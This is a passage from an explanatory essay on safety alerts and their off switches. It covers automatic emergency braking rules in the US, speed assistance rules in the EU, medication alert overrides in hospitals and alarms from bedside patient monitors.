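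The industry also argued that drivers would resent a system they could not turn off, and that a ban would lead to substantially more false braking. NHTSA did not accept either claim. It noted that such systems had been on sale for years and held that letting drivers turn off a poor system was not the solution to its manufacturer's engineering problems. This last point is probably the best argument for the ban, because a manufacturer loses less by leaving a system bad if drivers can switch it off.

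A third objection was that drivers might turn off automatic braking by using the switch that some cars have for electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. In some designs that switch might disable both systems, so a driver who wanted only to stop phantom braking would lose both protections. NHTSA answered that carmakers decide whether to link the two functions, and that automatic braking would come back on the next time the car started.

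### Volkswagen's European data

The most useful evidence on this question came from Volkswagen, which submitted records of over 12 million trips by more than 30,000 cars. The cars were built to a United Nations regulation that applies in Europe. Under it, drivers can turn automatic braking off only with at least two deliberate actions, and the system comes back on at the next start. Drivers turned the system off on fewer than 0.005% of trips, and did so more than ten times in only 0.2% of the cars.

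Those percentages equal about 60 cars and 600 trips. Sixty cars that each turned automatic braking off more than ten times would account for almost all of those trips, so a few dozen drivers probably did nearly all the switching off.

NHTSA rejected the data because roads and driving habits differ between Europe and the US. Those differences are real, and the figures come from one company with an interest in the outcome. But US drivers would have to behave very differently to change the conclusion. If every trip carries the same risk, they would have to turn the system off on 1% of trips, 200 times the European rate, to lose even 1% of its benefit.

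In the 2023 dealership study, automatic braking was off in 7% of the cars where the off setting carries over to the next start. That is at least 1,400 times the share of trips with it switched off in Volkswagen's data. The two samples cover different countries and vehicles, and the pickups raise the US figure. Still, such a wide gap suggests that turning the system back on at every start preserves nearly all of the protection, and that banning the switch adds little. The case for a ban then depends mainly on whether it forces carmakers to build better systems.

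### Where the US rule stood in late 2026

No manufacturer has had to comply with FMVSS 127 yet. The rule set a deadline of September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back two years, to 2031 and 2032. Its administrator said in the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

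This is a change of tone from two years earlier, when NHTSA cited rapid progress as proof that carmakers could meet the 2029 date. In a test at 43.5 mph, the share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run had risen from 10% to 56% in a single model year. Both statements can be true, because the standard also requires cars to avoid collisions at 62 mph and with pedestrians in the dark.

The announcement lists no change to the ban on a dedicated switch. But NHTSA asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, and that evidence could reopen the question. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous, in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). A court challenge to the standard has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road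 Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

Automatic braking is already common in new US cars despite the delay. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have now fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The pledge requires far less of the system than the federal standard does. A car can qualify by slowing by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph. Carmakers may also keep fitting off switches until the federal standard applies.

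### The European rule on speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance works out the current speed limit from road signs, digital maps or both, and displays it. If the driver exceeds the limit, the system either warns them or tries to hold the car's speed down. The EU has required it on new models since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/...* (2021) requires that drivers be able to turn the system off, either completely or just the part that warns or slows the car. It also allows carmakers to let drivers silence a single warning, or keep a visual warning without the sound. The whole system comes back on at the next start, whatever the driver turned off. Turning it back on by hand must take no more steps than turning it off, and a light must show when it is fully off.

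In good conditions, the system must recognise a new speed limit within two seconds of passing the sign. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* explains that approval also involves a road test of about 250 miles, in which the car must have the right limit for at least 90% of the distance.

### Why 91% by distance can feel like 74%

In June 2026, Thatcham Research, the British insurers' testing body, published its own road tests of three cars. It measured how accurately each car identified the speed limit, both over the whole distance, as the EU does, and at each point where the limit changed. Autocar reports that the worst performer, an MG ZS, had the right limit for 91.3% of the distance, just above the EU threshold, but was right at only 74.3% of the changes. The best, a BMW i5, scored 98.39% and 90.3%.

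Suppose, for illustration, that each car drove 250 miles and met 100 changes of limit.

| Over 250 miles with 100 changes | MG ZS | BMW i5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the car got wrong | about 26 | about 10 |
| Distance with the wrong limit | 22 miles | 4 miles |
| Average length of each error | 0.85 miles | 0.4 miles |
| Average distance between changes | 2.5 miles | 2.5 miles |

The MG's errors were therefore about a third as long as the average stretch between changes, and the BMW's about a sixth, however many changes there were. Either the cars made most of their errors on short stretches, such as those in towns and roadworks, or they corrected the errors partway along.

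A car that reads one sign correctly can be scored as accurate for twenty miles of motorway if the limit stays the same. The driver gains almost nothing from the display on that stretch, because they already know the limit. They need the system when the limit changes, which is also when they are most likely to notice it. Under the EU rules, a car that always displays the limit must by default make a sound each time it detects a new one. With the MG's accuracy, a driver who checked the display at every change would find it wrong about one time in four.

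Only some errors in reading speed limits produce false warnings. If the car reads a 60 mph limit as 30, a driver doing 55 gets an unnecessary warning, but if it reads 30 as 60, the driver hears nothing and may not notice the error. Thatcham's published scores count both kinds of error equally, so they cannot be used to work out how many false warnings drivers would hear.

*Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that all three cars displayed speed limits that do not legally exist in the UK, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. When cruise control follows the detected limit, such a reading could make the car brake or accelerate sharply. Thatcham wants carmakers to filter out impossible values, which seems an easy improvement.

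Three cars are a small sample, though Thatcham considers their systems representative of 10% of those in new cars. The tests also took place on British roads, not in the EU, where the requirement applies. The tests are good evidence that a distance score can hide frequent errors, but weaker evidence of how common such errors are across Europe.

### What US drivers leave on

The US does not require speed assistance, so carmakers there choose the settings. In the 2023 dealership study, Cox and colleagues found that visual speed warnings were switched on in 70% of the 1,214 cars that had them. Of the 763 cars that could also give an audible warning, only 14% had it switched on.

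Factory settings explain some of the gap, though part of it is probably that drivers tolerate a flashing icon but not a beep. A 2017 Mazda manual shows that the car left the factory with the speed-limit display on and the warnings off. If other Mazdas had the same defaults, their owners mostly kept them, since 77% had the display on, 22% the visual warning and 2% the audible one. After adjustment for the age of the car and other factors, the audible warning was between about 9 and 51 times as likely to be on in the other brands that offered it as in Mazdas. The 14% therefore partly reflects how many people looked for a setting.

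Among cars that let the driver choose the warning threshold, those with the sound on tended to be set to warn later. About 70% of cars with only a visual warning gave it as soon as the driver passed the limit, compared with 53% of cars with the sound on. More than a quarter of the cars with the sound on waited until the driver was at least 10 mph over, compared with about 7% of the visual-only group. On the Mazdas and Hondas whose manuals the researchers checked, the default threshold was zero, so anyone who turned the sound on without changing it would have heard the warning at 1 or 2 mph over.

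The low rate of use for audible warnings matters because they reduce speeding, and visual warnings are easy to miss. Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that widespread use of audible warnings would cut fatal crashes by about 5%. If only 14% of cars had them on, the reduction would be nearer 0.7%.

### Would better accuracy win drivers over?

Evidence suggests that inaccuracy is only part of the reason drivers switch safety features off. Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani was confident that it was the cause, telling Auto Express' *Car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, "This is exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off." But Thatcham tested the cars and did not study why drivers turned the feature off. In AAMI's Australian survey, drivers who had turned a safety feature down or off were more likely to say that they did not need it than that they did not trust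 it.

People may have different reasons for feeling they do not need speed warnings. Some already watch their speed. If a driver never exceeds the limit, every speeding warning is false, so the warnings' positive predictive value is zero however good the system is. Better accuracy would still help these drivers a lot, because a perfect system would never warn them. They would have little reason to switch it off, although they would also gain little from it.

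Many others exceed the limit on purpose. Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *ISA in the USA?*, cite measurements from 2015 in which about 70% of drivers on US freeways were over the limit. For drivers who speed on purpose, most warnings are correct but unwanted, which makes them nuisance alarms. A more accurate system could be even more of a nuisance, because it would miss fewer signs and so detect their speeding more often.

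Reagan and Cicchino also surveyed 1,802 US drivers about speed assistance, describing one of three versions to each: a warning, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a limiter that stops the car from going faster. A little over 60% of those asked about the warning agreed that they would find it acceptable or keep it on, as did about half of those asked about each of the other two. Some of the rest were neutral rather than opposed, but many drivers were evidently unenthusiastic even though the descriptions didn't mention misread signs or other errors.

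The threshold made a much bigger difference. Only a quarter to a third of each group said they would accept an intervention at 1 to 2 mph over the limit, while majorities would accept one at 10 mph over. These are stated intentions, and the 14% found at dealerships is a reason to treat them cautiously. But they suggest that for many people the dispute is over how strictly a machine should enforce the limit.

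This is awkward for the EU rule, which allows carmakers a tolerance of at most 3%, or about 2 mph at 70 mph. A wider margin would probably persuade more drivers to leave the system on, but it would also allow more speeding. A fixed margin of 10 mph is least suitable where people walk, since drivers could reach 35 mph in a 25 mph street without a warning. Cox and colleagues suggest a percentage instead. A warning at 11% over the limit would sound at about 28 mph in that street and 78 mph on a 70 mph motorway.

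### Euro NCAP's 2026 tests

Euro NCAP, which independently rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has begun using its scores to address the accuracy problem. Its earlier procedure included a 60-mile drive. According to Autocar, the new one covers about 1,200 miles in at least three countries, in cars with sensors that record how the assistance systems respond. The 2026 programme also assesses how smoothly systems intervene, since an abrupt correction can annoy a driver even when it is justified.

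A draft of the protocol, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), gives a car two points if it identifies the right speed limit for more than 80% of the distance, and another two if it is right in more than 80% of individual events. Any car that already meets the EU's 90% requirement should pass the distance test easily. The event test is new, and based on Thatcham's figures, the BMW would pass it and the MG would fail.

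The incentive is modest, because the event score is worth only 2 of the draft's 12 points for speed-limit information, and a car could earn both while getting nearly one change in five wrong. Thatcham considers even the BMW's 90.3% too low for most drivers to accept. But carmakers advertise their star ratings, and a rating scheme can raise its thresholds more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

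### Should drivers have an off switch?

The argument for removing the switch is strongest when the system protects other people. A driver who disables automatic braking to avoid an annoyance also removes protection from pedestrians and the people in the car ahead, who have no say in the decision. If the system also stays off after the drive ends, one bad experience can leave it off for years.

Removing the off switch has drawbacks beyond the unusual situations that carmakers listed. Manufacturers can learn from a high switch-off rate that something is wrong, and they lose that signal if nobody can switch the system off. Determined users may also find cruder methods, as Conrail's engineers did when they put weights on the deadman pedal. A driver whose car keeps braking for no reason would have no remedy except a repair, which may not fix a fault in the design.

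For automatic braking, an off switch that resets at every start seems the better compromise on present evidence. It lets drivers with a real problem turn the system off and, if Volkswagen's data are any guide, keeps almost all of the benefit. NHTSA's position would be stronger if carmakers reduced phantom braking faster when they couldn't offer a switch, but nobody can observe that until the standard takes effect.

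A ban on switching off is much harder to justify for speed assistance. A system that gets one speed-limit change in four wrong should not be compulsory on every trip, especially if it can slow the car as well as warn the driver. The European Commission also holds the driver responsible for obeying the real limit, whatever the display shows. A ban would be easier to defend if the system were nearly always right and the driver could still override it briefly, for instance by pressing harder on the accelerator to overtake.

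Resetting may also work less well for speed warnings than for automatic braking. A driver who almost never experiences automatic braking has no reason to turn it off again each morning, but one who hears speed warnings every day does, and turning them off can become part of starting the car. The driver would then do it without judging whether the system might be useful on that trip, which would defeat the reset. US aviation guidance warns against this kind of reflex in controls that suppress alerts.

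*Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020), part of the EU vehicle-safety regulation, requires the European Commission to report by July 7, 2027 on the accuracy and error rate of speed assistance in real driving, and on how convenient users find the required safety systems. If the Commission also collects data on how often drivers turn speed assistance off, and after what kinds of error, it could test Thatcham's explanation directly.

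## Medication alerts in hospital software

A driver can switch off lane alerts permanently, but a hospital doctor usually has to dismiss drug warnings one at a time. Prescribing software logs each dismissal, so researchers know that doctors in most hospitals override most alerts. It is harder to establish whether those doctors were wrong, because someone has to review the patients' records and judge each case. Several teams have done this and found that the answer depends heavily on the kind of alert.

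### From order to override

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and now needs the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both makes bleeding much more likely. When the doctor orders the antibiotic, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, and in many systems against their age and kidney function. It looks up each pair of drugs in a database that hospitals often license from a commercial supplier. The supplier ranks the pairs by severity, and the hospital chooses the rank at which an alert appears.

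*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the next step at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. When the doctor tried to sign the orders, a window opened and blocked further work until they clicked "Erase Order" or "Override". A single order could set off as many as 21 alerts, which all appeared in the same window in the same font and colour. The doctor had to click again to see exactly which drugs interacted.

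Many systems also prompt doctors to give a reason when they override an alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts and chose "Will Monitor as Recommended" for 33% of the overrides.

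Monitoring the patient is often a sensible plan, but choosing that option from a menu doesn't commit anyone to doing it. The log would be more informative if the choice led to an action, for instance by prompting the doctor to order the relevant blood test.

### Why override rates vary so much

In the newest pooled analysis, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) estimated from 44 studies that doctors override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The interval describes uncertainty in the average, but individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Poly and colleagues, who included other kinds of alert, found a range of 46.2% to 96.2%.

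Override rates vary partly because researchers count overrides differently. Researchers at Bayview could not tell whether a doctor who erased an order then entered it again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts re-entering the same prescription within 48 hours as an override, because many doctors did this. The same behaviour would therefore produce a higher override rate in the second study.

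Override rates also depend on which types of alert are counted. In one study, doctors at a 793-bed hospital overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts (Becker's Hospital Review, *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*). Poly and colleagues list what appears to be the same study at 46.2%, the lowest rate in their range, probably because that figure covers more types of alert.

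Override rates also vary widely by setting and drug. In one study in the Poly review, doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department but 57% on general wards. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three English cardiology wards, who overrode 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, clinicians accepted between 2.2% and 43.1% of high-severity interaction alerts, depending on the drug classes involved.

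### How many overrides are mistakes

A study by Nanji and colleagues, included in Poly and colleagues' review, covered outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. The software checked about 2 million medication orders and produced 157,483 alerts. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of them, or 52.6%. The team examined the records behind 600 overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate. If that sample is representative, prescribers inappropriately overrode roughly a quarter of all alerts, about half the total override rate.

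The proportion varied widely by type of alert. The table shows these results beside those of a later study, also included in the Poly review, in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

| Type of alert | Outpatients: overridden | Outpatients: overrides judged appropriate | Intensive care: overridden | Intensive care: overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
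| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 84% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 92% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 97% | 88% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 2% | 14% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | not studied | not studied |
| Dose | not studied | not studied | 97% | 44% |

Outpatient prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. The override rates alone could not have revealed this difference.

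Many of the allergy alerts were nuisance alarms. In the Boston units, 99 overrides involved patients who had a recorded allergy to acetaminophen (paracetamol) and were being given it. Only 10 of those records were for acetaminophen alone. The rest listed it in combination with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, and that other drug may have caused the reaction. Alerts about prescribing two blood thinners together often appeared because a doctor was replacing one with the other and the software still counted the old drug as active.

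The kidney figures, 12% in one column and 88% in the other, differ because the alerts were different. The Boston hospital had spent years tailoring its own software so that kidney alerts appeared only when they mattered. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) studied its intensive care units in that period and found that only 27% of kidney overrides were appropriate. In 2015 the hospital moved to a commercial system and lost the tailoring. Alerts increased about fivefold, and half of the kidney overrides in the later study concerned potassium, magnesium and similar supplements, for which the old system had no active alerts. Doctors were now right to override most kidney alerts because most of them were trivial. A high rate of appropriate overrides therefore reflects well on the doctors but usually means that the system shows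 too many unnecessary alerts.

These judgements also depend on what each research team accepted as a good reason for an override. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed, but the share of overrides of interaction alerts judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. Even among outpatients in the same years, the share was 68% in one study in the Poly review, compared with 12% in the table. Different criteria must explain some of that gap.

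### Harm after inappropriate overrides

Only five of the 23 studies in the Poly review looked for harm to patients, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. In the most detailed, the Boston intensive care study, reviewers looked for injuries that the drug might have caused, without knowing whether the override had been judged appropriate. They found 16.5 possible or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The sixfold difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness.

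This ratio is based on only 56 events, and in 52 of them the drug was only a possible cause. Many of the events were changes in the heart's electrical rhythm that raise the risk of cardiac arrest but had not yet injured the patient. One patient had a cardiac arrest and later died, but that patient's heart rhythm was already abnormal on admission. Wong and colleagues found only seven adverse events in their earlier sample, drawn from more than 47,000 overridden alerts, and these too were more likely after mistaken overrides. Serious harm seems rare after any single override, but hospitals produce so many overrides that a small risk can add up.

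Alerts can also help when doctors override most of them. In the outpatient study, prescribers did not override 74,594 alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Interaction alerts did worse than most types, improving prescribing in 5 of 10 studies, while allergy alerts improved it in all 4. Few of the studies measured patient outcomes, and most did not meet the review's quality criteria, so the benefit to health is less certain than the effect on prescribing.

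### What counts as alert fatigue

Researchers often blame overrides on alert fatigue, a decline in attention after exposure to many alerts that needed no action. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews to learn how researchers measure this fatigue. Only one review gave a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

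The missing definition matters because a hospital that cuts its alerts to reduce fatigue won't solve the problem if doctors were overriding them for another reason, such as underestimating a particular risk. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. Worn-out doctors would be expected to override every type at a similarly high rate, including the important ones. If the rates differ greatly, doctors are probably still distinguishing between alerts, even if they sometimes misjudge them.

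By that test, the doctors in the table were paying attention to the alerts. In the Boston units, they overrode 2% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients and at least 84% of every other type. Outpatient prescribers overrode 29% of duplicate-drug alerts and 78% of kidney alerts. Their poor record on kidney alerts looks more like misjudgement than fatigue, and clearer information about the patient's kidneys might help more than reducing the number of alerts.

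Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. This is clearly better than counting overrides, because it wouldn't count a doctor who rightly dismisses useless alerts as fatigued. It would be laborious to apply, since reviewers must judge responses over a long period. It could also miss fatigue that set in before anyone began measuring. A hospital that has shown the same alerts for ten years may have no baseline from before its doctors grew tired of them. Ray and colleagues call the proposal hypothetical and say it needs testing.

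Family doctors use the term "alert fatigue" more loosely. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025) reviews nine studies of their views. The doctors complained about the number of alerts, doubted their accuracy and disliked having consultations interrupted, but they also welcomed the reassurance that they had not missed something. These are reasonable complaints about badly designed alerts, and a doctor could make all of them while still paying as much attention as before.

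### Ranking alerts by severity

If doctors see too many alerts of the same kind, a hospital can make the serious ones look and behave differently. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a year of alerts at two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One centre displayed alerts in tiers by severity, and the other displayed them all alike.

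| Alerts accepted | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All interaction alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

Doctors at the tiered hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, but that is little evidence of attention, because those alerts were hard stops that doctors could not dismiss. The moderate alerts are better evidence, since doctors accepted them almost three times as often where the display was tiered. However, the study covered two hospitals with different staff and patients, and the designs were not randomly assigned, so tiering may explain only part of the difference.

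A severity label seems to have much less effect on its own. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, clinicians accepted 10.4% of high-severity interaction alerts and 7.1% of low-severity ones. High-severity alerts made up 61.6% of the total, so doctors could not use the label to pick out the few to worry about.

Hospitals also lack an agreed scale for the severity of drug interactions. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, found no consensus on how many levels there should be or what to call them. They also point out that database suppliers rate each pair of drugs without information about the particular patient. More recently, *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compares the severity ratings in three databases and calls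 for a universal framework. Until there is one, the same prescription might be blocked in one hospital and produce no alert in another.

### The trial of a near-hard stop

Hard stops prevent doctors from clicking past a warning, so they are safe only if the blocked order is almost never the right one. A team at the University of Pennsylvania tested a hard stop on the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

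The hospital's pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two drugs together, but some kept doing it. Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all resident physicians, to either the existing phone calls or a new alert that blocked the order. The alert included a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

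The researchers called it a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could bypass it in two ways. They could phone the pharmacy or record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular form of pneumonia. They used the second option for only seven alerts.

The university's ethics board was so sure the alert would work that it at first questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. The board approved the trial only with monthly monitoring.

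The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. For the control group, they used the moments when the alert would have appeared.

| | Near-hard stop | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, shown or hypothetical | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

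With the new alert, the share of cases in which clinicians reordered the drug fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower. The effect was very large for a medication alert. It was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

The comparison may make the alert look somewhat more effective than it was. A pharmacist's phone call could easily come more than ten minutes after the order, and a prescription changed after such a call would not count as a success. A small number of people also triggered the alerts, about three or four each, so the trial had less information than 342 independent decisions would provide.

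After six months the ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the alert group had gone without treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive. The other two received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The researchers found no infection or clotting event in the records that the delays could have caused. But the board, which had at first worried about the patients who would not get the alert, considered the risk serious enough to withdraw the alert.

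If all four delayed patients were among the 52 whose orders triggered the alert, about 1 in 13 had a delay. If response rates for patients also matched those for alerts, the near-hard stop would have kept about 23 of the 52 from getting both drugs, or about six for every one delayed. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. That depends on how often the two drugs cause serious bleeding and how much harm a delay does, and the trial measured neither.

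The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. Clinicians who urgently needed the antibiotic saw an instruction to phone the pharmacy. Those ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic saw only an instruction to stop the antibiotic, which was no help if the patient needed both. A hard stop needs a quick way past it for every legitimate exception, and designers are unlikely to anticipate them all. Monthly monitoring caught this problem within half a year, but a hospital that installs such an alert as a routine software change might never check for it.

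### Showing fewer alerts

Bayview took the opposite approach in January 2014, when it stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Doctors erased 7.4% of the orders that set off an alert, up from 5.3% before the change.

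Those figures sound like a modest success, but the orders that set off only one alert give a less encouraging picture.

| Orders with a single alert | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Interaction alerts accepted | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |
| Allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Duplicate-drug alerts accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts almost doubled, but doctors accepted 223 fewer of them. The higher rate may not reflect a change in attention. If doctors had always accepted about 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would produce almost exactly these figures. According to the study, the two kinds could not be separated in the data from before the change, and a comparison of severe alerts alone might have found no difference.

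The hospital had also hoped that doctors with fewer interaction alerts to dismiss would pay more attention to the others. Doctors accepted duplicate-drug alerts as often as before, and allergy alerts slightly less often. Nobody measured harm to patients, so it is unknown whether accepting 223 fewer alerts caused any. Saving doctors thousands of interruptions is worthwhile in itself, but there is no evidence from Bayview that it made them more careful.

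Repeated alerts are a more promising target. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug. That makes sense, since a patient who has taken two drugs together for years without trouble is unlikely to need a new warning at each renewal. The Boston hospital already limited some repeats by showing its milder warnings about drugs for older patients only to the clinician who first placed the order, and not to colleagues who later reordered the drug or changed the dose.

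Silencing repeat alerts is risky because the patient's condition may have changed since the first warning. In the Boston intensive care study, 43 of the overridden kidney alerts involved a drug the patient had been taking at home. In seven of those cases, blood tests suggested that the kidneys were getting worse, and a rule that silenced all repeats would have hidden those alerts. Still, only one of the 56 adverse events in that study came from continuing a home medicine. A rule that hid repeats unless a relevant test result had worsened would probably remove many alerts at little risk, although it would need its own trial.

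### Sending alerts to pharmacists

A hospital can also let the doctor override an alert and have a pharmacist check the decision afterwards. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes this arrangement at a large teaching hospital. From 2019 to 2021, the hospital's software generated 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations.

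Prescribers accepted about one in eight alerts from the software but almost four in five recommendations from a pharmacist. This may be partly because people find a colleague harder to dismiss than an on-screen alert. But the pharmacists had also discarded nearly 97% of the overridden alerts before contacting prescribers, so the ones they raised were much more likely to matter.

These pharmacists had to review about 40 overrides for each prescription that changed, and a patient may have taken the first dose by the time a pharmacist looks. Better alert rules would reduce this work. Almost half of the alerts at this hospital were about combining two types of blood thinner. If many of them came from doctors switching a patient from one to the other, as in Boston, software that recognised a switch could remove a large share of all alerts.

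Something similar seems to hold outside hospitals. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, reviewers decided that only 1 alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The other alerts were irrelevant or concerned problems the doctor was already dealing with.

### What a filter should learn from

More precise filters use information about the patient to select the alerts worth showing. Some good evidence supports tailoring alerts in this way. Bakker and colleagues ran a randomized trial in the Netherlands of alerts tailored to intensive care. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, the alerts reduced high-risk drug combinations and shortened patients' stays in intensive care.

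Suppose that 100 of every 1,100 alerts justify action, the same 1 in 11 as among the older patients. A filter that hides 70% of the useless alerts and mistakenly hides 5% of the useful ones leaves 300 useless and 95 useful, which raises the share worth acting on from 9% to 24%. If doctors used to heed 30% of the useful alerts, they would have to heed 32% of the remaining 95 to make up for the five lost. That is a small improvement, but Bayview shows that it may not happen automatically.

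A machine-learning filter learns rules from past cases, so its value depends on what it is trained to predict. The easiest target is whether a doctor will override the alert, since hospitals have millions of logged examples, but it is also dangerous because the model would learn to repeat doctors' mistakes. Outpatient prescribers overrode 78% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. A model trained to hide the alerts that doctors usually dismiss would hide many of these.

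Training a filter on expert judgements would avoid that problem, but few are available. Nanji and colleagues reviewed 600 overrides, and the Boston team reviewed 2,448. Training on actual harm would be even harder, because the Boston study found only 56 possible or definite events. A hospital could still use these judgements to test a filter, even if it had too few to train one.

Vendors may prefer to show too many alerts because they fear that a patient will sue over one they left out. Hiding an alert also removes evidence of whether it would have been useful. But a hospital can log hidden alerts, as the General Motors cars in the lane-warning study recorded alerts that drivers had switched off. If pharmacists regularly reviewed a random sample of the hidden alerts, the hospital could estimate how many useful warnings its filter was hiding and restore an alert before many patients had gone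 without it.

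## Patient monitor alarms

A drug alert appears only when a doctor orders something, but a bedside monitor checks the patient all day and can sound when no nurse is in the room. Prescribing software also logs every dismissal, while a monitor's alarm log doesn't show who heard an alarm or why nobody came, so researchers have filmed nurses at work to find out.

### How a monitor raises an alarm

The monitor receives electrical signals from electrodes on the patient's chest, and often readings from an oxygen sensor and a pressure line in an artery. It calculates values such as heart rate and sounds an alarm when one stays outside its limits for a few seconds. Separate software checks for abnormal rhythms and, for example, signals that the heart has stopped if it detects no beat for five or six seconds. Technical alarms indicate problems such as a loose electrode.

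All of these signals are noisy. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a trace that looks like ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm. If the heartbeat is faint in the signal, the software may miss it and report a stopped heart. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, found that 67% of stopped-heart alarms were false. In 91% of the false ones they checked, a heartbeat was clearly visible in at least one of the electrodes' seven views of the heart. Software that used all seven views could probably have avoided most of these false alarms.

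To cope with the noise, staff silence alarms from the central desk without checking the patient, turn the volume down, switch alarms off, widen the alarm limits, or finish what they are doing before they respond. Widening the limits can be good care or a dangerous shortcut, depending on the patient.

One patient in the Drew study had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of about 130 to 135, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. The monitor produced 15,433 alarms for the fast rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, an average of 211 alarms an hour over six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message, but nobody did. The same changes might hide the first sign of a crisis in another patient.

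### Counting alarms in intensive care

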